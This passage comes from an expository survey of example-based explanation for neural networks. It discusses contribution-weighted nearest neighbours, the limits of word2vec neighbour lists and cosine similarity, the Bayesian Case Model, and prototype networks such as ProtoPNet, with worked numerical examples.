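Kenny and Keane conclude that local methods do better on average than global ones, but their results support this only for the three local methods based on contributions, which did best. The local linear model had a lower mean than sensitivity or perturbation. Kenny and Keane ran that model with code from LIME, a later method that also fits a linear model around the query, so Nugent and Cunningham's own program might have scored differently. Sensitivity, which the Korean group favoured, did worse than no weights on the breast cancer data, at 0.877 against 0.895.

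Most of the advantage of contributions came from the datasets with more than two classes. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra output weights in those networks help separate the classes. The way they built the contribution vectors probably also helped. For each case, their program used the contributions to the class the network had predicted, so the vectors that the search compared contained information about the prediction.

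Suppose, for example, that the query has activations $(0.51, 0.49)$ and a training case has $(0.49, 0.51)$. The first class uses only the first unit and the second class uses only the second, each with a weight of 1. The network puts the two cases in different classes, though their activation vectors are only 0.03 apart. Their contribution vectors are $(0.51, 0)$ and $(0, 0.51)$, which are 0.72 apart. A clear member of the first class with activations $(0.9, 0.2)$ has contributions $(0.9, 0)$, only 0.39 from the query's, so the search ranks it as nearer.

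Keane and colleagues regard this as a strength because the method finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query. This raises the agreement score, but for a badly written 4 that the network nearly classified as a 9, the search will tend to leave out the 9s that would have shown the user how close the decision was.

The second experiment compared matching on contributions with matching on plain activations, which is close to testing Caruana's method on larger networks. Kenny and Keane used convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (MNIST-Fashion) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Both searches used the same internal layer and a single nearest neighbour.

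| Dataset and network | Activations in layer | Agreement, activations | Agreement, contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 128 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a 572-layer network | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.984 |

The nearest image by activations had a different class from the network's prediction in almost 30% of the tests on the last network, which is a serious problem for anyone who shows only one neighbour. That network had learned its features from other images, and Kenny and Keane expect that adapting it to CIFAR-10 would have brought both scores closer to 1. These networks also had several classes, so the contribution vectors again included the predicted class.

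Kenny and Keane say that agreement doesn't measure whether the retrieved cases explain anything to a person. They offer a few images as a first indication that the cases can. In one, the network mistook a 6 for a 0, and the three nearest neighbours were all 0s that looked like 6s, which makes the mistake understandable. Computing the contributions for all 60,000 images took under two hours on a laptop, and each later search took less than 0.05 seconds.

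Keane and colleagues reported in 2021 that contributions had consistently given good explanations in further tests on classification and regression, though the same research group ran these tests. Others have since used similar measures for their own purposes. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) looks for images that resemble each other in the features that drive a neuron's response. It multiplies a network's activations by the weights that predict the response, then compares the results by cosine similarity. Most of the weights are close to zero, so most of the activations have little effect on the comparison.

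*NObSP* (2026) also retrieves training examples by the cosine similarity of their contribution vectors, computed for the predicted class. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the contributions, so a patient with contributions of $(1.0, 0.02)$ would perfectly match one with $(0.1, 0.002)$, even though the first has ten times the risk score.

### Research groups that did not cite one another

The groups could have compared these methods much earlier if they had known of each other's work. For their survey, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found 34 papers, describing 21 systems, in which a case-based system explained a neural network trained on the same data. The Irish researchers did not cite the Korean group, and Nugent and Cunningham's 2005 paper did not cite Caruana. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) describes the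 Irish work as independent. The paper on LIME, a method that became far better known, did not cite Nugent and Cunningham.

The reviews that credit Caruana with case-based explanation, some of which also credit a 2014 prototype method by Kim, Rudin and Shah, mostly omit the Korean and Irish groups. Citation counts don't explain the omission. In early 2019, Keane and Kenny counted 33 citations of Caruana's paper, 269 of the nine Korean papers and 236 of the five Irish ones, although many of these citations concerned other aspects of the work. Kenny and Keane's own comparison doesn't cite the 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues, although it uses distance between activations as its baseline for images and cites Shin, Park and Nugent.

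## Word2vec: nearest words as a view of what was learned

Word2vec, which a group at Google published in 2013, is a program that turns words into vectors. After it has processed a large amount of text, a user can enter a word and see the words whose vectors lie closest to that word's vector. Lipton describes Caruana's 1999 method of searching through hidden activations and adds that word2vec's developers "use such an approach". Papernot and McDaniel likewise write that "this technique was also applied" to word2vec. Word2vec's search is much like Caruana's, but it returns words instead of training examples and does not explain any particular prediction.

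### How skip-gram trains its vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, a model that predicts which words occur near a given word. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, a faster way to train the model.

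Take the sentence "the surgeon examined the patient" and count the two words on either side as nearby. The word "examined" then gives four training pairs, one with "surgeon", one with "patient" and two with "the". Every word has two vectors. The model uses the input vector $v$ when the word is the given one, and the context vector $u$ when it is the one to be predicted. For each pair the model computes

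$$\sigma(u \cdot v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u \cdot v}},$$

which is its estimate of the probability that the pair came from real text. The training program also makes up $k$ false pairs by putting random words in place of the context word. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

$$\log \sigma(u_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_{n_i} \cdot v_w),$$

where $w$ is the given word, $c$ the real context word and $n_1, \dots, n_k$ the random ones. This raises $\sigma(u \cdot v)$ for pairs that occur together and lowers it for the false pairs. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 false pairs useful for small datasets and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often.

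The false pairs are necessary because otherwise the model could get a nearly perfect score by giving every word the same long vector. *word2vec Explained* (2014) gives this argument and explains why each word needs two vectors. The word "dog" rarely occurs near another "dog", so the model should give that pair a low probability. With only one vector per word, that probability would be $\sigma(v \cdot v)$, which is never below 0.5.

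The model learns little from very common words. It learns more from seeing "France" near "Paris" than from seeing "France" near "the", because nearly every word occurs near "the". So the program discards each occurrence of a word with probability $1 - \sqrt{t/f}$, where $f$ is the word's share of the text and $t$ is a threshold, typically around $10^{-5}$. At that threshold, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

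Similar words end up close together because of how the program changes their vectors. When it processes a real pair, it moves $v_w$ a small step in the direction of $u_c$. "Surgeon" and "doctor" both occur near "patient", "hospital" and "operation", so the program keeps moving their input vectors towards the same context vectors. Two words can become neighbours in this way without ever appearing in the same sentence. Many opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", also occur near the same words, so they can become neighbours too.

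### Tables of nearest words

To show how good their vectors were, Mikolov and colleagues picked a few infrequent words and printed the nearest entries under their own model and three older sets of vectors. These are four of the words, with the results for the oldest of the rival sets, by Collobert and Weston:

| Query | Collobert and Weston | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Redmond | conyers, lubbock, keene | Redmond Wash., Redmond Washington, Microsoft |
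| ninjutsu | reiki, kohona, karate | ninja, martial arts, swordsmanship |
| graffiti | cheesecake, gossip, dioramas | spray paint, grafitti, taggers |
| capitulate | abdicate, accede, rearm | capitulation, capitulated, capitulating |

The list for "graffiti" is plainly better under skip-gram. For "capitulate", the better list depends on what the reader wants, since the older vectors return other verbs while skip-gram returns forms of the same word. The models also differ in several ways at once. Skip-gram was trained on about 30 billion words, two to three orders of magnitude more than was usual in earlier work, and its vectors had 1,000 entries, compared with 50 for Collobert and Weston's. It also treated common phrases such as "spray paint" as single items. Mikolov and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the amount of data.

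A second table compares two versions of skip-gram that differ in how they were trained. For "Vasco de Gama", the version with negative sampling returned "Lingsugur", a town in India, and the other returned "Italian explorer". The second answer looks much better because his vector was near those of explorers, but Vasco da Gama was Portuguese, so a reader who took the neighbour as a description of him would get his nationality wrong.

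Mikolov and colleagues knew that such tables are weak evidence, and they wanted a harder test. In the first paper they note that earlier papers typically printed example words with their most similar words and judged the matches intuitively, and that it is easy to show that "France" is similar to "Italy".

### Arithmetic with words

That test used analogies. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", the program computes

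$$x = v_{\text{biggest}} - v_{\text{big}} + v_{\text{small}}$$

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $x$. The test set has 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact expected word counts as correct. The best skip-gram model in the first paper, with 1,000 entries per vector and 6 billion words of text, answered 65.6% of the questions.

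The same paper includes a table of examples, some of them wrong. The pair France and Paris correctly gives "Rome" for Italy and "Tokyo" for Japan. The pair copper and Cu gives "Zn" for zinc but "plutonium" for uranium. From Microsoft and Ballmer, its chief executive at the time, the program produces "Jobs" for Apple but "Yahoo" for Google. From Japan and sushi, it produces "bratwurst" for Germany, "tapas" for France and "pizza" for the USA. Under the test's strict rule, this table would score about 60%.

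One detail of the procedure makes the results look more impressive than they are. Before searching, the program removes the words in the question from the list of possible answers. Suppose that the four vectors are

$$v_{\text{big}} = (4,0,0), \quad v_{\text{biggest}} = (4,0,1), \quad v_{\text{small}} = (0,4,0), \quad v_{\text{smallest}} = (0,4,3).$$

Then $x = (0,4,1)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with "small" and 0.92 with "smallest", so the nearest word is "small", one of the words in the question. The program answers "smallest" only because it excludes "small". It would have given the same answer without the subtraction if "smallest" was already the nearest neighbour of "small".

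A correct answer can therefore come from an ordinary list of neighbours, even if the arithmetic contributes very little. According to *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features* (2017), Linzen showed in 2016 that many successes on such tasks relied more on the structure of neighbourhoods than on consistent shifts between words. Still, Mikolov and colleagues improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points when they averaged the shift over ten example pairs instead of using one, which suggests that the pairs share a common shift but that any single pair gives a noisy estimate of it.

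The second paper also adds vectors. The four nearest entries to "Czech" plus "currency" are "koruna", "Check crown", "Polish zolty" and "CTK". For "Russian" plus "river", "Moscow" comes first and "Volga River" second. Mikolov and colleagues explain this from the training objective. In the original form of skip-gram, the probability of context word $c$ near word $w$ is proportional to $e^{u_c \cdot v_w}$, so

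$$e^{u_c \cdot (v_a + v_b)} = e^{u_c \cdot v_a}\, e^{u_c \cdot v_b}.$$

Adding two input vectors multiplies the two sets of probabilities, up to a constant, so a context word scores highly only if both words make it likely. This explains well what the sum predicts. It explains the table less completely, because the search compares the sum with the input vectors of other words, while the argument is about context vectors.

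### A map of countries and capitals

The best-known figure in the second paper is a two-dimensional plot with countries on one side and their capitals on the other. The lines joining each country to its capital are roughly parallel. Mikolov and colleagues point out that they gave the model no explicit information about what a capital city is.

To draw the plot, they used principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept two directions and dropped the other 998. Since they plotted only countries and capitals, the difference between the two groups was likely to be among the main directions. A plot of the same countries with other words might have shown something else, such as the difference between Europe and Asia.

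A flat plot also generally can't preserve all the distances between the vectors. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 words can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat plot only three can. PCA never makes a distance longer, so two words that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. But two words that appear side by side may differ greatly in the directions PCA dropped.

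Lipton mentions another common technique, t-SNE, which draws a plot in which nearby points are likely to appear close together. It is better at keeping neighbours together, but the gaps between its clusters don't reliably show how different the clusters are. A word's full list of neighbours is more reliable evidence than either kind of plot.

### Whether the lists continue Caruana's method

Neither word2vec paper cites Caruana. The first has 32 references and the second 20, largely on language models and word vectors. According to the first paper, the practice of printing a word's nearest neighbours came from that literature. Neither paper suggests that it came from case-based explanation. Lipton claims only that the two approaches are alike. Papernot and McDaniel go further and list word2vec among the "follow-ups" of Caruana's paper. This suggests that word2vec built on Caruana's work, which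 the references do not support.

Comparing word2vec's word vectors resembles Caruana's 1999 method in one respect, because both compare hidden activations. Skip-gram can be drawn as a small network whose input is a single word and whose hidden layer outputs that word's vector $v$.

Suppose someone wanted to explain one of the model's predictions, for example that "patient" is likely to occur near "surgeon". The training examples are pairs of words taken from text. Every pair that begins with "surgeon" has the same hidden vector, so they are all at distance zero from the query. Caruana's search would return the other occurrences of "surgeon", thousands of them in a large collection, with no way to rank them. Word2vec's users ignore these occurrences and list the nearest other words in the vocabulary.

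The resulting list summarises how training affected a word over all its occurrences. If "doctor" comes first in the list for "surgeon", no single sentence in the training text corresponds to that entry, and the reader cannot check it as a physician could check an old patient's record. The list is also the same for every prediction, whether the model is predicting "patient" or "salary".

Both accounts describe the purpose of the lists correctly. Lipton says they are used to examine what relationships the model has learned, and Papernot and McDaniel write of visualising relationships between words. A list of words suits that purpose. It is only when the lists appear under the heading of explaining *decisions* that they seem to do more than they can.

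### What cosine similarity ignores

The list of nearest words shows only part of what the model learned. The model's predictions depend on the dot product $u \cdot v$ of an input vector and a context vector, but the search compares only input vectors, by cosine similarity.

Since cosine similarity ignores length, the vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$ count as a perfect match. But for a context word with $u = (1, 0)$, the model gives the first word a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and the second $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 55 to 1. The Euclidean distance in Caruana's method limited how far apart two scores could be, but cosine similarity does not.

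Rescaling is a more serious problem, as it was for distances in the pneumonia network. Suppose we multiply the first entry of every input vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every context vector by 3. For two words, A and B, and one context word, the predictions stay the same but the cosine does not:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector of A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Input vector of B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
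| Context vector | (1, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.5) |
| Prediction for A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Prediction for B | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0 | 0.8 |

A and B are unrelated before the change and close neighbours after it.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this problem in the linear models that recommendation services use. These models give a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training includes a penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, any rescaling of the axes gives an equally good solution, so the cosines depend on which solution the program returns. In one of these solutions, each item has a cosine similarity of zero with every other item. If the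 penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines.

To illustrate this, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known groups. They trained both kinds of model with 50 entries per vector and plotted the similarities between all pairs of items. Three rescalings of the first model, none of them extreme, gave very different pictures, and the second model gave yet another. They judged the pictures by eye, without scoring how well each recovered the groups, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how much the similarities vary than of which are right.

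*Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (2018) shows that skip-gram with negative sampling has the same freedom. One can apply any invertible matrix to the input vectors and undo it in the context vectors without changing the objective. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts $K \times K$ degrees of freedom for vectors with $K$ entries, or 90,000 for a typical $K$ of 300. It proposes fixing $K$ of the context vectors in advance. This makes the vectors from different runs directly comparable, but the cosines still depend on the values chosen for the fixed vectors.

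Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) conclude in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the tests researchers use to rank word vectors depend on cosines, so one set of vectors may beat another largely because of which of the equivalent solutions each program returned.

In practice word2vec's choice is less free than this algebra suggests. Let $e$ be the error on a pair (1 for a real pair or 0 for a false one, minus the predicted probability) and $\eta$ the size of the step. The program updates each entry $i$ of the two vectors by

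$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta e\, u_i, \qquad u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta e\, v_i.$$

When $\eta$ is small, $v_i^2$ and $u_i^2$ both change by about $2 \eta e\, u_i v_i$. If both sets of vectors start close to zero, then on each axis the sum of squares over all input vectors stays close to the sum over all context vectors. Stretching an axis by 3, as in the table, would make the input sum 81 times the context sum, so ordinary training would not produce that solution.

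Word2vec's cosines are not arbitrary, because the training procedure determines them, but other cosines would allow equally good predictions. Steck and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their own unique solution gives the best similarities. They also acknowledge that word2vec's word similarities were impressive at the time, and mention its way of sampling false pairs as one method of correcting for popularity during training.

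They suggest several ways round the problem, including training the model on cosine similarity from the start and comparing the model's predictions instead of its vectors. For word2vec, the second option means comparing words by their dot products with all the context vectors. Rescaling the axes does not change these dot products, so it cannot affect the result.

### Lists that change from one run to the next

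Word2vec starts from random vectors and draws its false pairs at random, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. This would not matter if the neighbours stayed the same. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, tested whether they do. They took a word's ten nearest neighbours in two sets of vectors and counted how many the lists had in common. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) writes the same measure as

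$$\text{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{k},$$

where $N_1(w)$ and $N_2(w)$ are the two lists and $k$ is their length.

In one example, Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times* and each time listed the ten words nearest to "international". The first and second lists shared four words, the first and third shared three, and the second and third shared five, so the average stability was 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three. One list included "chairwoman" and "philadelphia", and another included "jazz" and "glimmerglass", an opera festival.

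In the full study, Wendlandt and colleagues compared 2,521 words across seven collections of text, three methods and five vector lengths. They trained each method that has a random component five times in each setting. Numerals had the highest average stability, at 47%, while nouns averaged 30% and verbs 31%. These averages appear to include comparisons between different texts and methods as well as between repeated runs, so they probably don't measure the effect of chance alone. Among vectors trained on the same kind of text, those from GloVe, a method that first counts how often words occur together, were the most stable, and those from word2vec were much less stable.

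Rare words are less stable, but words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable too. In a regression that also accounted for the text, the method and the part of speech, a word's frequency explained almost none of the remaining variation in stability. The position at which a word first appeared in the training text had the largest weights, but leaving that information out reduced the share of variation explained only from 0.301 to 0.291. About 70% of the variation was unexplained either way.

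Antoniak and Mimno (2018) wrote *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* for different users, historians and social scientists who read neighbour lists as evidence about the people who wrote a text. In vectors trained on sports articles from the *New York Times*, for example, the neighbours of "marijuana" include "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions". On a science forum on Reddit they include "tobacco" and "caffeine", and in the rulings of a US appeals court "cocaine", "heroin" and "kilograms". A historian might take the last list as evidence that the court thinks of marijuana as a hard drug. Antoniak and Mimno asked whether a small change in the documents would change such a list.

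They used six collections, two each from the *New York Times*, Reddit and the federal appeals courts, and four methods, including skip-gram and GloVe. For each combination they trained 50 models in each of three settings, 3,600 models in all:

- **Fixed:** the same documents in the same order, so that only the method's own randomness can change the result.
- **Shuffled:** the same documents in a different order each time.
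- **Bootstrap:** a random sample of the documents, drawn with replacement, so that some appear more than once and about a third of them not at all.

They then tracked the similarities of 20 query words in each collection. Shuffling the documents added little variation beyond that in the fixed setting. Bootstrap sampling added considerably more for most methods, which means that the lists of nearest words depended on whether particular documents were in the collection. The effect was larger for small collections and for those with long documents.

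The lists of nearest words could change completely from one run to the next. In one run on the rulings of an appeals court, the words nearest to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery. In a second run, on another sample of the same rulings, they concerned jails, visits and pain, and in a third they concerned family members and parts of the body. Any of the three lists could support a plausible story about how the court saw abortion, and a researcher who trained only one model would have had no reason to doubt the list it produced.

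Antoniak and Mimno recommend never relying on a single model for such comparisons, and instead averaging the similarities over several bootstrap samples. They found about 20 samples to be enough. Using several samples also gives a measure of uncertainty for each word in the list, which an ordinary table of neighbours lacks.

One reasonable defense of word2vec is that these studies used small collections. The *New York Times* arts articles came to about 28,000 sentences, whereas the tables in the second word2vec paper came from about 30 billion words. Antoniak and Mimno found that lists vary more when the collection is smaller, so lists from very large collections should be steadier. This is of little help to historians, who usually cannot add to the documents that survive.

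The second reply is that most people use word vectors as input to another model and never look at the neighbours. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures instability as the percentage of the later model's predictions that change when it uses a different set of vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues found some support for this reply by training a network to label parts of speech. With the word vectors held fixed, the network was 85.0% accurate, and its errors depended more clearly on how stable the words were. When training could also adjust the vectors, accuracy rose to 95.5%, and the vectors of the least stable words generally changed most. The later network seems to compensate for much of the instability, which still affects anyone who reads the list of neighbours directly.

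### Words that appear in too many lists

Some words, known as hubs, appear in the neighbour lists of a great many others, so a word in a list of ten neighbours may not have anything in particular to do with the query. For example, if 100 specialised words each have a vector along a different axis, the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. A general word whose vector has the same positive value on all 100 axes has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ with each of them, so it comes first in all 100 lists.

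The relation is one-sided, because the general word's own list can hold only ten of the hundred. Hubs also displace other words. If every list has ten entries, each word appears in ten lists on average, so for every hub that appears in hundreds of lists, many words must appear in few or none.

A reader who sees only one list cannot recognise a hub. If the general word heads the list for "graffiti", it looks like a finding about graffiti. A cosine as low as 0.1 indicates a weak match, but published tables often show only the words. A program can find hubs in advance by counting how many lists each word in the vocabulary appears in.

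### Neighbours in newer language models

Word2vec gives "bank" one vector, whether the text is about money or rivers. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. A search for the nearest vectors can then return other occurrences, each with its sentence. If those sentences come from the training text, these results are closer to Caruana's method than word2vec's lists of words are, because the reader sees training examples.

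The doubts about cosine similarity apply to these models too. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT vectors with human judgements in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They found that cosine understates how similar frequent words are, both to other words and to other occurrences of the same word, even after allowing for words with several meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space. If so, a list of nearest occurrences would be less reliable for common words.

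Another difficulty is anisotropy, which means that the vectors favour some directions over others. In an extreme case, they all point roughly the same way. If we add 10 to the first entry of both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98, even though the difference between them is unchanged. With vectors like these, almost every pair of texts looks similar, and tiny differences in cosine decide their ranking. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model, meant to catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

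Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) defend cosine similarity in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. The cosine is a sum with one term per axis, but on the original axes the separate terms mean little. They therefore use independent component analysis (ICA) to transform the vectors to axes that are as statistically independent as possible. Many of these axes have a recognisable meaning, and most words have values near zero on most of them. Each term then measures how much meaning two words share along one axis, and a statistical test identifies the terms that are too large to be due to chance. A display built on this could show that "surgeon" and "doctor" are neighbours mainly because of an axis for medicine, which an ordinary list of neighbours does not reveal.

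ICA may also help with the rescaling problem. It usually begins by centring the vectors and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If somebody had first stretched an axis by 3, this step would undo the stretch, so the cosines computed afterwards would not change. But giving every direction equal weight is still a choice, and it has the same drawback as weighting hidden units equally in Caruana's method.

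## Prototypes and cases built into the model

Besides word2vec, Papernot and McDaniel name three other works as "notable follow-ups" to Caruana's paper. Only one of them, the Bayesian Case Model, shows the user a training example, and none searches the hidden layer of a neural network. The Bayesian Case Model's examples are part of the model itself, whereas Caruana's method looks them up afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, one of its three developers, later worked on two neural networks that also aimed to build examples into the model.

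### Two follow-ups that show no examples

Graph-Sparse LDA (Doshi-Velez, Wallace and Adams, 2014) is a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The "documents" can also be patients and the "words" their diagnoses. A topic may then contain more than a hundred diagnoses, too many for a doctor to take in. Graph-Sparse LDA shortens the description using an existing hierarchy of medical terms, so that one broad term can stand for many narrow ones.

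They tried this on the records of 3,804 patients with autism. One topic linked autism with epilepsy and intellectual disability. The new model described most of that topic in 6 terms, while an earlier model needed 119. However, the new model doesn't give a doctor another patient to compare with her own.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write sentences about photographs of birds. One sentence says that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. Training rewards a sentence for resembling people's descriptions of the photograph, and for containing enough detail that a second program can name the species from the sentence alone. The researchers aim to justify the answer rather than explain how the network reached it, which they call "introspection".

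The model that writes the sentence receives the predicted species as an input, so it produces a justification for that species whether or not the prediction is right. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful bird, the sentence mentioned colours that were not in the picture. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a separate model to check for this by looking for each phrase of the sentence in the image.

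Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system generated for 91 images. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, but random ranking would have given 3. The second-best version, at 2.92, was not given the photograph and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species.

### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a method, first presented in 2014, that sorts data into clusters without labels. The method describes each cluster by one real observation, the prototype, and a short list of the features that matter for that cluster. In a collection of recipes, for example, it chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype of one cluster and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the important ingredients.

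The model assumes that the members of a cluster copy their prototype on the important features and are free to differ on the rest. For cluster $s$ and feature $j$, each possible value $v$ gets the weight

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} \lambda(1+c) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is important and } v \text{ is the prototype's value,} \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the user sets. Suppose that the feature is colour, with the values red, blue and yellow, and that the prototype is blue. Kim and colleagues mostly used $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$. If colour is important, the weights are 51 for blue and 1 each for red and yellow, so on average a member of the cluster is blue with probability $51/53$, or 96%. If colour is unimportant, each value has a probability of one third.

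The program must find the clusters, the prototypes and the important features together, because each depends on the other two. It starts from a random arrangement and repeatedly redraws one part while holding the others fixed. A feature is likely to count as important if most members of the cluster share the prototype's value for it. An observation is likely to become the prototype if its values on the important features are common in the cluster. An observation can also belong partly to several clusters, as a person who watches both horror and action films would.

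On handwritten digits, the important features included blank pixels. An empty area on the left, for example, distinguishes a 7 from a 9, which has part of its loop there. In the early rounds, the program mostly picked pixels near the border, where nearly all digits are blank and therefore agree.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people understood the clusters. They showed 24 participants the ingredients of a recipe, without its name, and asked them to choose its cluster from four to six options. Each participant answered eight questions with prototypes from the Bayesian Case Model as the options and eight with lists of the top ingredients from LDA. The prototypes and the LDA lists had the same number of ingredients, and half the participants saw the prototypes first.

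Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time with prototypes (165 of 192 answers) and 71.3% of the time with LDA's lists (137 of 192), a difference of a little over one correct answer per person. The difference was statistically significant. Participants took about the same time per question with both methods, 32 seconds on average. They did not prefer either format, which suggests they were unaware that they had done better with the prototypes.

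Participants saw the prototypes without their important features marked, so the experiment is evidence for showing a real example but not for marking its important features. It also doesn't show that the choice of example matters. A real recipe is a coherent dish, while the top ingredients of a topic may not go together, so a recipe picked at random from the cluster might have done as well as the prototype. Participants also didn't have to understand a prediction. To classify a new observation, the program passes its mixture of clusters to a separate classifier, and the prototype doesn't explain what that classifier does.

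The word "follow-up" also overstates the link to Caruana. Kim and colleagues cite 33 works, several on case-based reasoning, but not Caruana's paper.

### A network that compares the input with prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, put prototypes inside a neural network. Their network for handwritten digits has an encoder $f$, which turns an image of 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers. The next layer, called the prototype layer, holds 15 learned vectors $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ of the same length and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each of them:

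$$d_j = \lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert^2.$$

The output layer multiplies these distances by weights to get a score for each digit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The image affects the prediction only through the 15 distances.

A decoder does the encoder's job in reverse and turns 40 numbers into an image. It has no part in the prediction, but it can draw a picture of any prototype. These pictures are not training examples, although training pushes the prototypes towards real images. The quantity that training minimises has four terms:

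$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2.$$

- $E$ is the usual classification error.
- $R$ is the difference between each training image and the picture that the decoder makes from its 40 numbers. A small $R$ means that the decoder's pictures are reliable, at least for real images.
- $R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image. It keeps prototypes close to real examples.
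- $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype. It makes the prototypes spread out and cover the data.

Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on a second network, which recognised the viewing angle of a car in a picture. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly the same and parts of the data had no prototype. With both terms, all the decoded cars came out in the same average colour, so a viewer could see that colour was irrelevant to the angle, which a single photograph of a red car would not have made clear.

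The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly on these small tasks. The digit network was right on 99.22% of test images, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. For cars, the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, but the test set had only 154 images, so the difference is one image.

Li and colleagues published the weights and distances for one test image, a 6, so readers can recompute its scores. Three of the prototypes look like a 6, and they are the closest to the image, at squared distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. The nearest prototype of another digit is a 0, at 0.70. The table gives these four prototypes' contributions to the scores for 6 and for 0, which had the second-highest score (all figures rounded).

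| | Contribution to the score for 6 | Contribution to the score for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Three prototypes of 6 | −9.2 | −1.4 |
| Prototype of 0 | 1.3 | −18.0 |
| Eleven other prototypes | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Total | 24.3 | 10.2 |

The three matching prototypes lower the score for 6. A prototype usually has a large negative weight for its own digit, so the score for that digit falls as the image gets farther from the prototype. The three 6s are close to the image, so they take off only 9.2 points. If each had been at a distance of 1.3, like many of the other prototypes, they would have taken off about 43 points, and the network would not have predicted 6. The prototype of 0 takes 18 points off the score for 0 because the image is too far from it.

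The network therefore classifies images largely by elimination. Someone who saw only the nearest prototype would learn that the image resembles a certain 6, but not that the network ruled out the other digits because the image was too far from their prototypes.

### ProtoPNet and the parts of an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training data are natural photographs. Their network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and shows pieces of real training images instead. It compares parts of images, so a bird's head can match one prototype and its wing another.

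For its main test, ProtoPNet had to tell apart 200 species of bird. Its convolutional layers reduce a photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a vector of between 128 and 512 numbers. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The network compares every prototype with all 49 positions and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{z} \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

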